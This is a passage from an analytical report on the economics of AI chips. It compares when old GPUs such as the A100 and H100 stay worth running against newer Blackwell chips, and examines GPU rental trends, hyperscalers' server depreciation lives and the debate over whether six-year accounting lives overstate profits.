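
r₁/k₁ > (r₂ − p)/k₂

The old chip earns r₁ per hour and draws k₁ kilowatts, while the new one earns r₂ and draws k₂. The new chip's purchase cost is p per hour of expected service, which counts because the owner can still avoid it. Running costs don't affect the choice because data centres mostly charge for electricity, cooling and space by the kilowatt, so a full building costs roughly the same to run whichever chips are in it.

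### An A100 passes the first test

Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists an A100 at $1.35 an hour on one rental marketplace on 8 October 2026. At the start of September, customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity on offer, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. For the running cost, Zeoli estimates $0.05 an hour for electricity and $0.36 for hosting. Together these give:

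- revenue: $1.35 × 0.9 = $1.22 an hour
- running cost: $0.05 + $0.36 = $0.41 an hour

Zeoli's electricity estimate looks low. Nvidia rates its server with eight A100s at up to 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.81 kilowatts per GPU, which would cost $0.08 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Even if electricity cost three times the estimate, the A100 would still easily be worth running. An owner with spare room in its own building would save little more than the electricity by switching the chip off, so the chip could earn even less and still be worth running.

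At 90% occupancy, the A100 would fail the first test only if its rent fell below $0.46 an hour. Zeoli calculates that A100 rents have fallen by 18% a year since 2020. At that pace, rent would take another five and a half years to fall from $1.35 to $0.46, by which time the oldest A100s would be nearly twelve. Rents have probably fallen more slowly than Zeoli calculates, because his figure starts from Amazon's list price of $4.10 and ends with the rates of cheaper providers.

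### The same A100 can fail the second

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists 28 November rents of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200, a Blackwell GPU. The table converts these rents, and the A100's $1.35, into revenue per kilowatt, assuming 90% occupancy for all three. Power draw and peak 16-bit speed come from Nvidia's specifications for eight-GPU servers.

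| GPU | Rent per hour | Power per GPU, with its share of the server | Revenue per kilowatt per year | Peak computing per kilowatt (A100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 | 0.81 kW | $13,100 | 1.0 |
| H100 | $2.95 | 1.28 kW | $18,200 | 2.0 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 1.79 kW | $42,000 | 3.3 |

The purchase cost of new chips comes from a contract between Microsoft and IREN, a company that builds and rents out AI data centres. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, reports that IREN's servers for this contract cost $5.8 billion for 200 megawatts, or $29,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years at 9% interest, the rate on some of IREN's other borrowing, that is about $7,500 a year. The second test then gives:

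- A100: $13,100 per kilowatt per year
- B200: $42,000 − $7,500 = $34,500 per kilowatt per year

The A100 and H100 both fail this test by a wide margin. These figures leave out network equipment and the cost of refitting the building, but neither is likely to close a gap of more than $21,000 a year. EconoTimes doesn't name the price index it uses, but the B200 rent is supported by CoreWeave, which told investors that contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt per year, or $40,000 per kilowatt.

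The result is much less clear for an owner who sells capacity on long contracts. Ornn puts the five-year rent at 80% of the one-month rent for an A100 but only 54% for a B200. At 80% of the one-month rent of $1.35 an hour, an A100 would earn about $11,700 per kilowatt per year if the customer paid for every hour. Cape Fear Advisors calculated what several five-year contracts for new capacity pay, including the average for Nscale, another AI cloud company.

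| Terms | New capacity, revenue per kilowatt per year | After purchase cost | A100 on similar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 at November's rent | $42,000 | $34,500 | $13,100 |
| CoreWeave, three to six months | About $40,000 | $32,500 | $13,100 |
| B200, five years, using Ornn's 54% | $25,100 | $17,600 | $11,700 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN, five years | $18,200–18,700 | $10,700–11,200 | $11,700 |
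| Nscale's average contract | $13,450 | $5,950 | $11,700 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN, five years | $9,700 | $2,200 | $11,700 |

The A100 passes against all three actual long-term contracts, though only narrowly against Nvidia's. This doesn't mean an owner should turn down new chips today, because the contracts date from different times, and any signed before rents rose in 2026 understate what a new chip can earn now. And Ornn's five-year rents are analysts' estimates, not offers an owner could accept.

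But the table does show why a high short-term rent exaggerates the case for replacement. A new chip has to earn back its price over several years, and its rent will probably fall during that time. Ornn's figures imply that a B200 will rent for 31% as much in its fourth and fifth years as it does now. Based on November's rental price, that is about $2.95 an hour, the same as an H100 today.

### How much better does the new chip have to be?

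If rents are proportional to the amount of computing a chip does, the second test becomes a test of performance per watt. The old chip fails once a new one does more than

1 + (new chip's purchase cost per kilowatt per year ÷ old chip's revenue per kilowatt per year)

times as much work per kilowatt. For the A100 this is 1 + 7,500 ÷ 13,100, or about 1.6. A single generation can exceed that, since the H100's peak computing per kilowatt is twice the A100's. Rents don't have to follow performance this closely, but the B200 does 3.3 times as much peak computing per kilowatt as the A100 and earns 3.2 times as much.

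Gains on real work can be larger than gains in peak speed, especially when newer chips have faster memory and use numbers with fewer bits. Kshirsagar puts the GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose processor, at four to five times the speed of an H100 in inference. If that compares single GPUs, the GB200 does three to four times as much work per kilowatt, given that its rack draws about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU.

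*AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar's second post on the subject for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a much higher figure. It cites the price-data company Silicon Data as showing that Blackwell chips are "roughly 25x more efficient". Nvidia advertised gains of up to 25 times when it launched Blackwell, for inference with a very large model. As a general figure, this is hard to reconcile with rents. A B200 draws 1.4 times as much power as an H100, so at 25 times the efficiency it would do 35 times as much work for 3.2 times the rent, and hardly anyone would still rent an H100.

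### What has happened to rents

H100 rents fell by about three-quarters between 2023 and late 2025, then recovered part of the loss.

| Date | H100 price per hour | Type of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Rental | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data rate | Princeton CITP |
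| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

Comparing the 2023 peak with the $1.70 of October 2025 exaggerates the fall, because $1.70 was the rate on a one-year contract, and customers who commit for a year pay less per hour. In Ornn's figures for August 2026, the one-year H100 rent was 86% of the one-month rent. If the discount was similar in October 2025, $1.70 corresponds to about $2.00 on a one-month contract, close to Silicon Data's $2.10 two months later.

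Advertised prices can also overstate what renters pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while the transaction index stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports for Axios that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply. CoreWeave told investors that its prices rose by about 25% in July across its types of GPU. Ornn found that A100 rents rose by 20% between March and September, even though providers were offering 13% more A100 capacity.

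A renewal at CoreWeave also suggests that customers still want A100s. Longer contracts usually come with lower hourly prices, but the company says it renewed some of its older A100 capacity for three years on terms typical of a one-year contract.

Higher rents mean an A100 can make more money than it did a year ago, but it can still be a worse use of scarce power because B200 rents have risen faster. Silicon Data's figures show that B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November, considerably more than those of the H100 and A100, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

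Resale prices are a poorer guide than rents, because operators seldom sell installed racks. Cape Fear Advisors explains that the building's power and cooling are scarcer than the chips, so an operator whose contract ends usually finds another customer and leaves the rack in place. Loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also bar them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Individual accelerators are resold, but none of these companies uses those prices to value its equipment.

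The rent limits what a used chip can be worth. On the figures above, an A100 brings in about $7,000 a year after running costs. If its rent fell by 18% a year, it would bring in about $16,000 over three years, so a buyer who expected to run it that long shouldn't pay more.

### The case for fast obsolescence

Nvidia argues that old training chips remain useful for years in inference and other lighter work. Kshirsagar replies in *AI Chip Lifespans* that this could justify an accounting life of five or six years only if there were enough buyers for the old chips, new supply didn't overwhelm the market, and rental prices reflected strong demand. He doubts all three. Most businesses rent their AI services from large cloud companies and have no use for a second-hand GPU. A buyer also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies that have old chips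 to sell.

He compares the effect of new chips to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25–30% of their value a year. Nvidia can have the same effect without cutting prices, because a better chip at a similar price also makes the old one less attractive.

His evidence from rents is the weakest part of the argument. He wrote in December 2025, near the bottom of the market, that rents had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin. But the A100 rent he cites, $1.35, is more than three times Zeoli's estimate of the running cost. H100 rents have since risen by about 40%, if the December and November figures are comparable. A shortage of buyers also matters less when the owner can rent the chip out instead of selling it.

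Kshirsagar's point about power is much stronger. He argues that a chip in a building without spare power becomes uneconomical once newer chips earn several times as much per kilowatt. Both the A100 and the H100 fail this second test at short-term rental rates.

Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. According to his figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disagrees and puts the useful life of the company's chips and servers at five to six years.

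Brightman's calculation doesn't show that the owner should switch the chip off in year four. He counts an accelerator as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running cost, a yearly share of its purchase price and the cost of capital. On a $30,000 chip, the share of the purchase price could be $5,000 a year. Without that charge, a $4,400 loss would become a $600 surplus, and the chip would pass the first test.

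Zeoli's estimate for year four is far more favourable. He assumes an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs of $0.40 an hour, it earns about $50,000 in its first two years and still earns about $12,000 in year four, at the contract rent of $2.35 an hour.

How quickly a chip pays for itself depends heavily on when it was bought. The 2023 buyer recovered the full price within two years because rents were high. At December 2025's rent of $2.10, the same chip would take almost four years to pay for itself. Brightman's warning is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a chip than to someone who already owns one.

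He also argues that about two-thirds of the hyperscalers' AI spending replaces capacity that has lost its value, leaving only a third for growth. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it has never retired a working A100 server.

### Why owners keep chips that fail the second test

An owner may be unable to replace an A100 with a B200 because new chips are scarce, the old ones are under contract, or refitting an air-cooled building for liquid-cooled racks costs too much. Until the owner can replace the chip, the first test applies, even in a building with no spare power.

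Demand for inference has helped old chips to pass it. Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, calculated what it costs to generate a million tokens on rented GPUs running at full capacity:

| GPU | Llama-2-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 (estimated) | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on hardware of their choice. The second uses only a small part of its network for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. The A100 was the cheapest of the three for this model, but the A100 and H100 measurements used different software setups, so the gap between them is uncertain.

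The A100 does well in this comparison partly because its rent is so low. Customers who can wait a little longer for an answer have good reason to choose it, but the low rent also makes it a poor use of the owner's power. Ornn doesn't claim that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 rents.

Better software may also raise the value of old chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Wallstreetcn's *Token越来越便宜，为什么GPU反而更值钱了？* that small models have become so capable that an H100 can now produce many more useful tokens. He says the chip earns more per day even though each token sells for less.

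Patel's argument holds only if customers' total spending keeps up. Phillips reports that use of AI has surged but growth in spending on it has slowed sharply, because prices have fallen so far. If companies that sell AI services earn less per token while paying more for GPUs, they can't bid up rents indefinitely.

There are already signs of weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus late in 2026, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that some developers may have committed to more servers than they can use. Rental prices were mixed in the last week of November, falling by 5.7% for the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, but rising for the B200, H200 and H100.

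The longer record also gives less reason for confidence than the 2026 rise alone. Sternstein (2026), writing in the venture capital firm a16z's *Charts of the Week*, found in October that every GPU in Ornn's price series rented for more than it had in January. Rents were 9–143% above a straight line falling to zero over six years. But he adds that A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below that line than above it, and that most of the improvement came after April.

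### Both tests depend on newer chips

The second test compares an old chip with a new one that could replace it. If no new chips were available, the alternative would be an empty rack, so only the first test would apply. An A100 that now fails the second test by more than $21,000 per kilowatt per year would then be worth running as long as it earned more than its running cost.

The result of the first test would probably change too. Rents fall largely because newer chips add capacity and do the same work more cheaply, and the 2026 rise shows that rents can go up when demand outgrows supply. A collapse in demand could still push rents down, and repairs would cost more as spare parts ran out. But the 18% annual fall in A100 rents was measured while Nvidia was releasing and shipping better chips, so it can't be projected to a period after those shipments stop.

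## Over how many years do large operators write off their servers?

Most large operators write off their servers over five or six years, up from three or four in 2020. This period is each company's own forecast of how long it will use the equipment, and neither rents nor failure rates determine it directly.

### How the yearly charge works

Under straight-line depreciation, with its equal yearly charges, a company that buys $60 billion of servers reports an expense of:

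- over three years: $60 billion ÷ 3 = $20 billion a year
- over six years: $60 billion ÷ 6 = $10 billion a year

With the longer life, yearly profit before tax is $10 billion higher for three years and $10 billion lower for the next three. The total charge is the same, and the company has already spent the cash either way. But if the company buys more servers each year than the year before, the lower charges on new servers outweigh the extra charges on old ones, and its profits stay higher for as long as the growth lasts.

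The example assumes that the servers are worth nothing at the end. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that a company should subtract from the purchase price whatever it expects to recover when it disposes of the equipment. If the owner planned to sell the servers for $24 billion after three years, it would charge ($60 billion − $24 billion) ÷ 3 = $12 billion a year, not much more than the six-year figure.

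Cooper also explains that under both US and international rules, an asset's accounting life is how long the company itself expects to use it. Two companies can therefore correctly choose different lives for the same chip if one plans to replace it sooner.

### What happens when a company changes its estimate

A company that changes its estimate leaves its past accounts alone and spreads the remaining book value over the remaining years. Suppose the owner of the $60 billion of servers starts with a six-year life and cuts it to five after two years:

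- charged so far: 2 × $10 billion = $20 billion
- remaining book value: $40 billion
- remaining life: 5 − 2 = 3 years
- new charge: $40 billion ÷ 3 = $13.3 billion a year

If the company had chosen five years at the start, it would have charged $12 billion every year. The later charges are higher because they make up for the lower earlier ones.

Lengthening the life has the opposite effect. If the company moves from a four-year life to a six-year life after two years, the annual charge drops from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, although the same servers would have cost $10 billion a year on a six-year life from the start. The jump in profit right after a change is therefore a poor guide to how the longer life will affect profit on newer servers.

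When a company changes its estimate of how long its servers will last, US rules require it to disclose the effect on profit if that effect is material. The company must correct earlier accounts only if the old estimate was an error. An estimate that turns out wrong counts as an error only if the company misused or overlooked facts it had at the time.

Auditors must judge whether the accounting life a company chooses is reasonable. They can test the company's data and method, make their own estimate, or look at what happened after the end of the year. They must also watch for bias, such as a series of changes that all raise profit. For servers, the most useful evidence is the company's record of when it retired earlier machines, but this record is little help for a type of machine the company has only just begun to buy.

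### When a company has to write servers down

The impairment test is a separate check on whether an asset is still worth its book value. US companies must run it on equipment only when there is a warning sign, such as a steep fall in market prices or a plan to dispose of the equipment well before its accounting life ends.

The company first adds up the cash it expects the equipment to bring in, without discounting later years. If the total is at least the book value, the company doesn't write the equipment down. Otherwise, it writes the equipment down to its fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay, and can't reverse the write-down.

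Suppose the servers have a book value of $40 billion and four years left. If the owner expects them to bring in $11 billion a year after running costs, the total is $44 billion and no write-down is needed, even if a buyer would pay only $30 billion. At $9 billion a year, the total is $36 billion, which is less than book value, so the owner has to write them down to the $30 billion a buyer would pay.

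Companies also apply the test to the smallest group of assets that brings in cash largely independently of the rest. In a cloud business, that group can include many kinds of server, so profitable machines can offset unprofitable ones and prevent a write-down. The lack of a write-down is therefore weak evidence that every chip is worth its book value.

### Accounting lives since 2020

The table shows how many years companies take to write off their servers and the date each change took effect. Some companies use slightly different periods for network equipment.

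| Company | Changes since 2020 | Latest stated life | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Jan 2020: 3 to 4; Jan 2022: 4 to 5; Jan 2024: 5 to 6; Jan 2025: 6 to 5 for a subset | 5–6 | Dec 2025 |
| Microsoft | July 2020: 3 to 4; July 2022: 4 to 6 | 2–6 | June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Jan 2021: 3 to 4; Jan 2023: 4 to 6 | 6 | 2025 |
| Meta | Mid-2022: 4 to 4.5; late 2022: 4.5 to 5; Jan 2025: 5 to 5.5 | 5.5 for most | Dec 2025 |
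| Oracle | Fiscal 2023: 4 to 5; fiscal 2025: 5 to 6 | 6 | Fiscal 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 since 2023 | 6 | 2025 |
| Nebius | – | 4 | 2025 |

Of these changes, only Amazon's in 2025 shortened the assumed life of servers. The others lengthened it, often adding billions of dollars to earnings. Elder's Financial Times article *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* puts the effect of Alphabet's 2023 change on that year's earnings at $3 billion.

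Companies usually attributed the longer lives to better operation. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2022 that software investments had made the company more efficient at running its servers and network equipment, according to the trade site The Stack.

Microsoft's move to six years took effect before the first H100s reached customers, and Alphabet's came only a few months after those deliveries began, so neither company can have based its figure on how H100s age. They were extending lives for fleets of mostly ordinary servers, and then applied those lives as accelerators took a growing share of spending.

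CoreWeave and Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, both rent out Nvidia GPUs, but CoreWeave writes off its servers over six years and Nebius over four. For $60 billion of servers, annual depreciation would be $10 billion on CoreWeave's schedule and $15 billion on Nebius's. An investor who compares their profits without adjusting for this difference will overrate CoreWeave or underrate Nebius.

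Microsoft writes off servers and network equipment over two to six years, according to its annual report for the year to June 2026, which does not specify which equipment gets which life. It writes off leased equipment over the lease term if that is shorter, so a server with a six-year life and a four-year lease is written off in four years.

### Microsoft's change in 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft announced that it would depreciate its data-centre and office buildings over 25 years instead of 15. The change doesn't apply to the servers inside them, and Microsoft expects it to add very little to operating profit in the first year.

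The longer building life has a larger effect on reported capital spending. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life is a finance lease, which Microsoft counts as capital spending. Companies commonly take "most" to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it can become an operating lease, which Microsoft doesn't count. Microsoft now expects to report about $175 billion of capital spending for 2026, but its investment plans are otherwise unchanged.

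### Amazon shortens, Meta lengthens

In January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions.

Amazon cut the life of "a subset" of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The change raised Amazon's depreciation for the year by $1.4 billion and lowered its net income by $1.0 billion, or $0.10 per share.

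The effect grew during the year as Amazon bought more equipment. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists extra depreciation of $217 million in the first quarter, $280 million in the second and $392 million in the third, which leaves about $500 million for the fourth.

Amazon doesn't disclose how large the subset is, but the $1.4 billion gives a rough upper limit. Shortening a new server's useful life from six years to five raises its yearly depreciation from one-sixth of its cost to one-fifth, a difference of one-thirtieth. If all the equipment were new, its total cost would have averaged 30 × $1.4 billion = $42 billion over the year. The true figure is probably lower, because catching up on past depreciation makes the increase a larger share of cost for most older equipment.

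Amazon also retired some equipment early. The accounting newsletter Deep Quarry reports that the early retirements led to $920 million of accelerated depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, and that Amazon expected them to reduce operating income by a further $0.6 billion in 2025. These costs are separate from the $1.4 billion, which comes from equipment that Amazon kept but now writes off faster.

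Amazon's early retirement of equipment doesn't necessarily contradict Matt Garman's statement that AWS has never retired a working A100 server. Garman was talking only about the A100, and the equipment Amazon retired could have been older accelerators, ordinary servers or network gear.

Meta, by contrast, announced in its results for 2024 that it would lengthen the useful life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years, and forecast that this would cut 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. According to Meta's annual report for 2025, as quoted by Hudson Labs, the change reduced depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 per share.

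Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, presented the longer server life as an efficiency gain. Ravi Gomatam of the accounting research firm Zion Research Group told The Star that there may be good reasons for such a change, but that it also improves short-term profit (*Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year*, 2025).

| | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accounting life | 6 to 5 years, subset | 5 to 5.5 years, most servers |
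| Effect on 2025 depreciation | +$1.4 billion | −$2.92 billion |
| Effect on 2025 net income | −$1.0 billion | +$2.59 billion |
| Equipment counted | Owned at end of 2024 or bought in 2025 | In service at end of 2024 |

The last row means that Meta's figures leave out servers it installed during 2025. The longer life also lowered the depreciation charge on those servers, so the full effect on Meta's profit was larger than $2.59 billion.

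The two changes brought the companies' estimates closer together, although they look like a disagreement about how fast AI hardware ages. Amazon went from six years to five for some equipment and kept six for the rest, while Meta went from five years to 5.5 for most of its equipment. Amazon rents servers to outside customers and Meta mainly uses its own, so they could also reasonably expect to keep the same chip for different periods.

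### Why the number isn't a chip's lifetime

Most of these companies put accelerators, ordinary servers and often network equipment in one category. A six-year life for that category could cover both accelerators the company expects to replace after four years and switches it expects to keep for eight.

Microsoft spent $41 billion on capital investment in the quarter to June 2026. About two-thirds of that, or about $27 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, but Microsoft doesn't disclose how much was for GPUs alone. Writing off the $27 billion over six years would add $4.6 billion a year to depreciation, and writing it off over four years would add $6.8 billion a year.

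International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. US rules allow this but don't require it. Cooper considers the lack of a requirement a bigger problem than the lives companies choose, and argues that it may make depreciation on AI equipment too low in the early years.

To see why, suppose $60 billion of equipment consists of $40 billion of accelerators that last four years and $20 billion of other equipment that lasts ten. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years:

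- one six-year life: $60 billion ÷ 6 = $10 billion a year
- separate lives: $40 billion ÷ 4 + $20 billion ÷ 10 = $12 billion a year for the first four years

With separate useful lives, the charge then falls to $2 billion a year. Using a single useful life understates the early cost by $2 billion a year, even though the company has estimated the average life correctly.

Outsiders can't undo this averaging because companies don't publish the ages and costs of their accelerators. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal chose to study Meta because it discloses more about its chip numbers than its rivals do. He still had to reconstruct the makeup of its fleet from public data and his own assumptions.

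A new US disclosure rule will help only a little. From its 2028 fiscal year, Microsoft will have to show how much depreciation is in each main expense line, such as cost of revenue or research, but it won't have to separate GPUs from other equipment.

### Tax follows a different schedule

US tax law sets its own schedule for deducting the cost of a server, separate from the useful life a company assumes in its accounts. It normally puts computers in a five-year class, with larger deductions in the early years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of qualifying equipment in its first year of use if they acquired it after 19 January 2025.

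For $60 billion of qualifying servers on a six-year accounting life, the first-year figures would be:

- deduction for tax: $60 billion
- charge in the reported accounts: $10 billion
- federal tax postponed, at 21%: 0.21 × ($60 billion − $10 billion) = $10.5 billion

This assumes that the company has enough taxable income to use the whole deduction. It pays the $10.5 billion over the next five years, when it has no deduction left for these servers but still reports $10 billion of depreciation a year. It records the amount not yet paid as a deferred tax liability. Shortening the accounting life to three years would reduce its reported profit but not change its tax deductions.

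Tax changes can also distort reported profit for reasons unrelated to how long servers last. In October 2025, Meta reported that the new law would greatly reduce its US federal tax payments, though part of that saving comes from the law's changes to the treatment of research costs. In the same quarter, Meta took a one-time, non-cash tax charge of $15.93 billion because a separate minimum tax made some of its future tax benefits less valuable. Its net income fell to $2.7 billion from $15.7 billion a year earlier.

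## Is a six-year accounting life too long?

The accelerators that operators bought in 2020 and 2021 have already earned money for longer than the two to three years that the best-known critic of six-year lives allows. Nobody yet knows whether the far larger purchases of 2025 and 2026 will earn money for six years.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of inflating their profits by assuming that servers last too long. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), that figure compares the lives in use with the two to three years that Burry considers realistic. Fortune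 (2025) reports his estimate that profits would be inflated by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Those percentages apply only to 2028, according to Parker's *The Useful Life Question*.

Burry doesn't dispute that older chips lasted, but he argues that the past is no longer a guide because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, rather than every 18 to 24 months. If each generation is also much more efficient, the old ones could soon not be worth running. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* supports the direction of the argument, though not the exact total, and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the H100's generation once Blackwell was shipping: "You couldn't give Hoppers away." But customers were still paying about $2.95 an hour for an H100 in November 2026.

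### Where $176 billion could come from

A simple model reproduces Burry's total, although he may have used different inputs. Suppose the five companies together buy $176 billion of short-lived equipment in each of the three years and write it off over six years when three would be right. If they charge a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase, each year's purchases give:

- correct charge: $176 billion ÷ 3 = $58.7 billion a year
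- reported charge: $176 billion ÷ 6 = $29.3 billion a year
- shortfall: $29.3 billion a year

In 2026, the shortfall affects one year's purchases, in 2027 two and in 2028 three. The total is $29.3 billion + $58.7 billion + $88 billion = $176 billion. More generally, if the companies buy P of equipment a year and its true life is L years, where L is between three and six, the three-year shortfall is

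6P × (1/L − 1/6)

Purchases of $176 billion a year were a reasonable assumption at the time. A forecast quoted by DSHR (2025) put the five companies' capital investment at over $1 trillion from 2024 to 2026. By Zeoli's figures, the four largest buyers spent about $230 billion of that in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, leaving around $400 billion for 2026. The assumption required less than half of that remainder to go on short-lived equipment. Friedman gets a similar result, a shortfall of $50–60 billion a year, from more than $600 billion of GPUs bought over several years.

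Spending then grew much faster. By September 2026, the four largest buyers planned to spend about $670 billion that year. If two-thirds of that went to short-lived equipment, as at Microsoft, they would spend nearly $450 billion on such equipment. The table shows the shortfall for 2026–2028 at both levels of purchases.

| True life | Buying $176 billion a year | Buying $450 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
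| 2 years | $264 billion | $675 billion |
| 3 years | $176 billion | $450 billion |
| 4 years | $88 billion | $225 billion |
| 5 years | $35 billion | $90 billion |
| 6 years | 0 | 0 |

If Burry is right about a three-year life, his total is now probably too low. But a four-year life would halve the depreciation shortfall, and a five-year life would cut it by four-fifths.

The right-hand column is probably too high for accelerators alone, because short-lived equipment includes ordinary servers. Both columns are based on a six-year accounting life, but Meta uses 5.5 years and Amazon uses five for some equipment. At 5.5 years, the shortfall on a three-year chip is 9% smaller. If companies buy evenly through the year instead of on 1 January, the figures for three to five years fall by a quarter. The model excludes equipment bought before 2026. Purchases from 2025 would add to the shortfall,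 while purchases from 2024 or earlier would reduce it.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the years chosen. A company using the three-year schedule would finish depreciating its 2026 purchases in 2028, while one using six years would continue until 2031. If purchases stayed at $176 billion a year, the annual shortfall in depreciation would peak at $88 billion in 2028, the last year of Burry's period, and disappear by 2031. Even then, the equipment would remain on the books at $264 billion more than under the three-year schedule.

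### The replies from Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia answered in a memo to Wall Street analysts. According to The American Bazaar, it argued that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years based on observed lifespans and usage, and that A100s still had meaningful value well beyond two or three years. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* also quotes the memo's claim that GPUs remain useful and profitable "in many cases, for six years or more". Burry replied that he stood by his analysis.

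The point about customers' practice is weak, since that practice is what Burry is questioning, and Nvidia benefits if buyers expect its chips to last. The A100 is better evidence. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts the oldest A100s were still fully used, and credited software improvements. Like Google's statement about its old TPUs, this doesn't reveal how many of the original chips are left or how much they earn. But A100s rent for about three times their running cost, which gives some indication of their earnings and is hard to reconcile with a three-year economic life for that generation.

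A contract renewal also suggests that AI chips hold their value for longer than Burry estimated. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* reports that CoreWeave renewed an expiring H100 contract in late 2025 at a price within 5% of the old one. The H100 had been on the market for about three years by then, so Burry's estimate would have made the oldest ones nearly worthless. However, this was only one contract, and CoreWeave chose to publicise it.

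Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a different reason for long lives at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. According to Rajgopal, he argued that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Fortune (2025) gives this some support, reporting that the A100 has sped up two- to threefold since launch.

Faster software helps an old chip cover its running cost, but it helps much less where power is scarce, unless it speeds up old chips more than new ones. If an update doubled the output of both an A100 and a B200, the B200 would still do about three times as much work per kilowatt, so the owner would have the same reason to replace the A100.

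Burry cites a podcast interview in which Nadella said he didn't want to build whole gigawatts of data centres around one generation of chips, because later generations would need different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that six-year lives are fiction. MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground* more naturally reads it as a remark about spreading purchases over time. A company can sensibly avoid buying everything in one year whether its chips last three years or eight. And if new racks don't fit into old buildings, the chips already there may stay longer, since the owner can't easily use the building's power for anything better.

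MBI Deep Dives also gives an example of work that suits old chips. A video site such as YouTube could run a model overnight to produce a numerical "fingerprint" of each new video for use in search. Nobody is waiting for the result, so an extra 40 minutes hardly matters. Old GPUs would still do the job much faster and more cheaply than ordinary processors.

### The case that the accounting rules are the problem

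Cooper, writing for the investor site The Footnotes Analyst in September 2026, isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. He argues that managers have a reason to be realistic, because overestimating the life of equipment eventually leads to higher depreciation or a loss when the company retires it early. He cites the cost to Amazon of retiring equipment early.

This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the higher profits come first and the correction may come years later, perhaps under different managers. Cooper himself notes that companies may leave losses on disposal out of the adjusted profits they present to investors. While purchases are growing quickly, a correction to the value of old equipment is also small compared with the profits from new equipment.

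Cooper mainly criticizes the accounting rules. They let companies give accelerators and longer-lived equipment a single life, and they apply a changed estimate only to future years, which makes profits before and after the change hard to compare. He agrees with Burry that early depreciation may be too low, but he doesn't think this shows that anyone has manipulated the accounts.

### Right length, wrong pattern

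A chip can last all six years and still earn most of its money early. On Zeoli's figures, a $40,000 H100 bought in late 2023 brings in about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years.

Straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year. The alternative sum-of-years-digits method charges more at the start. For a six-year life, the digits add up to 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21, so the owner charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on.

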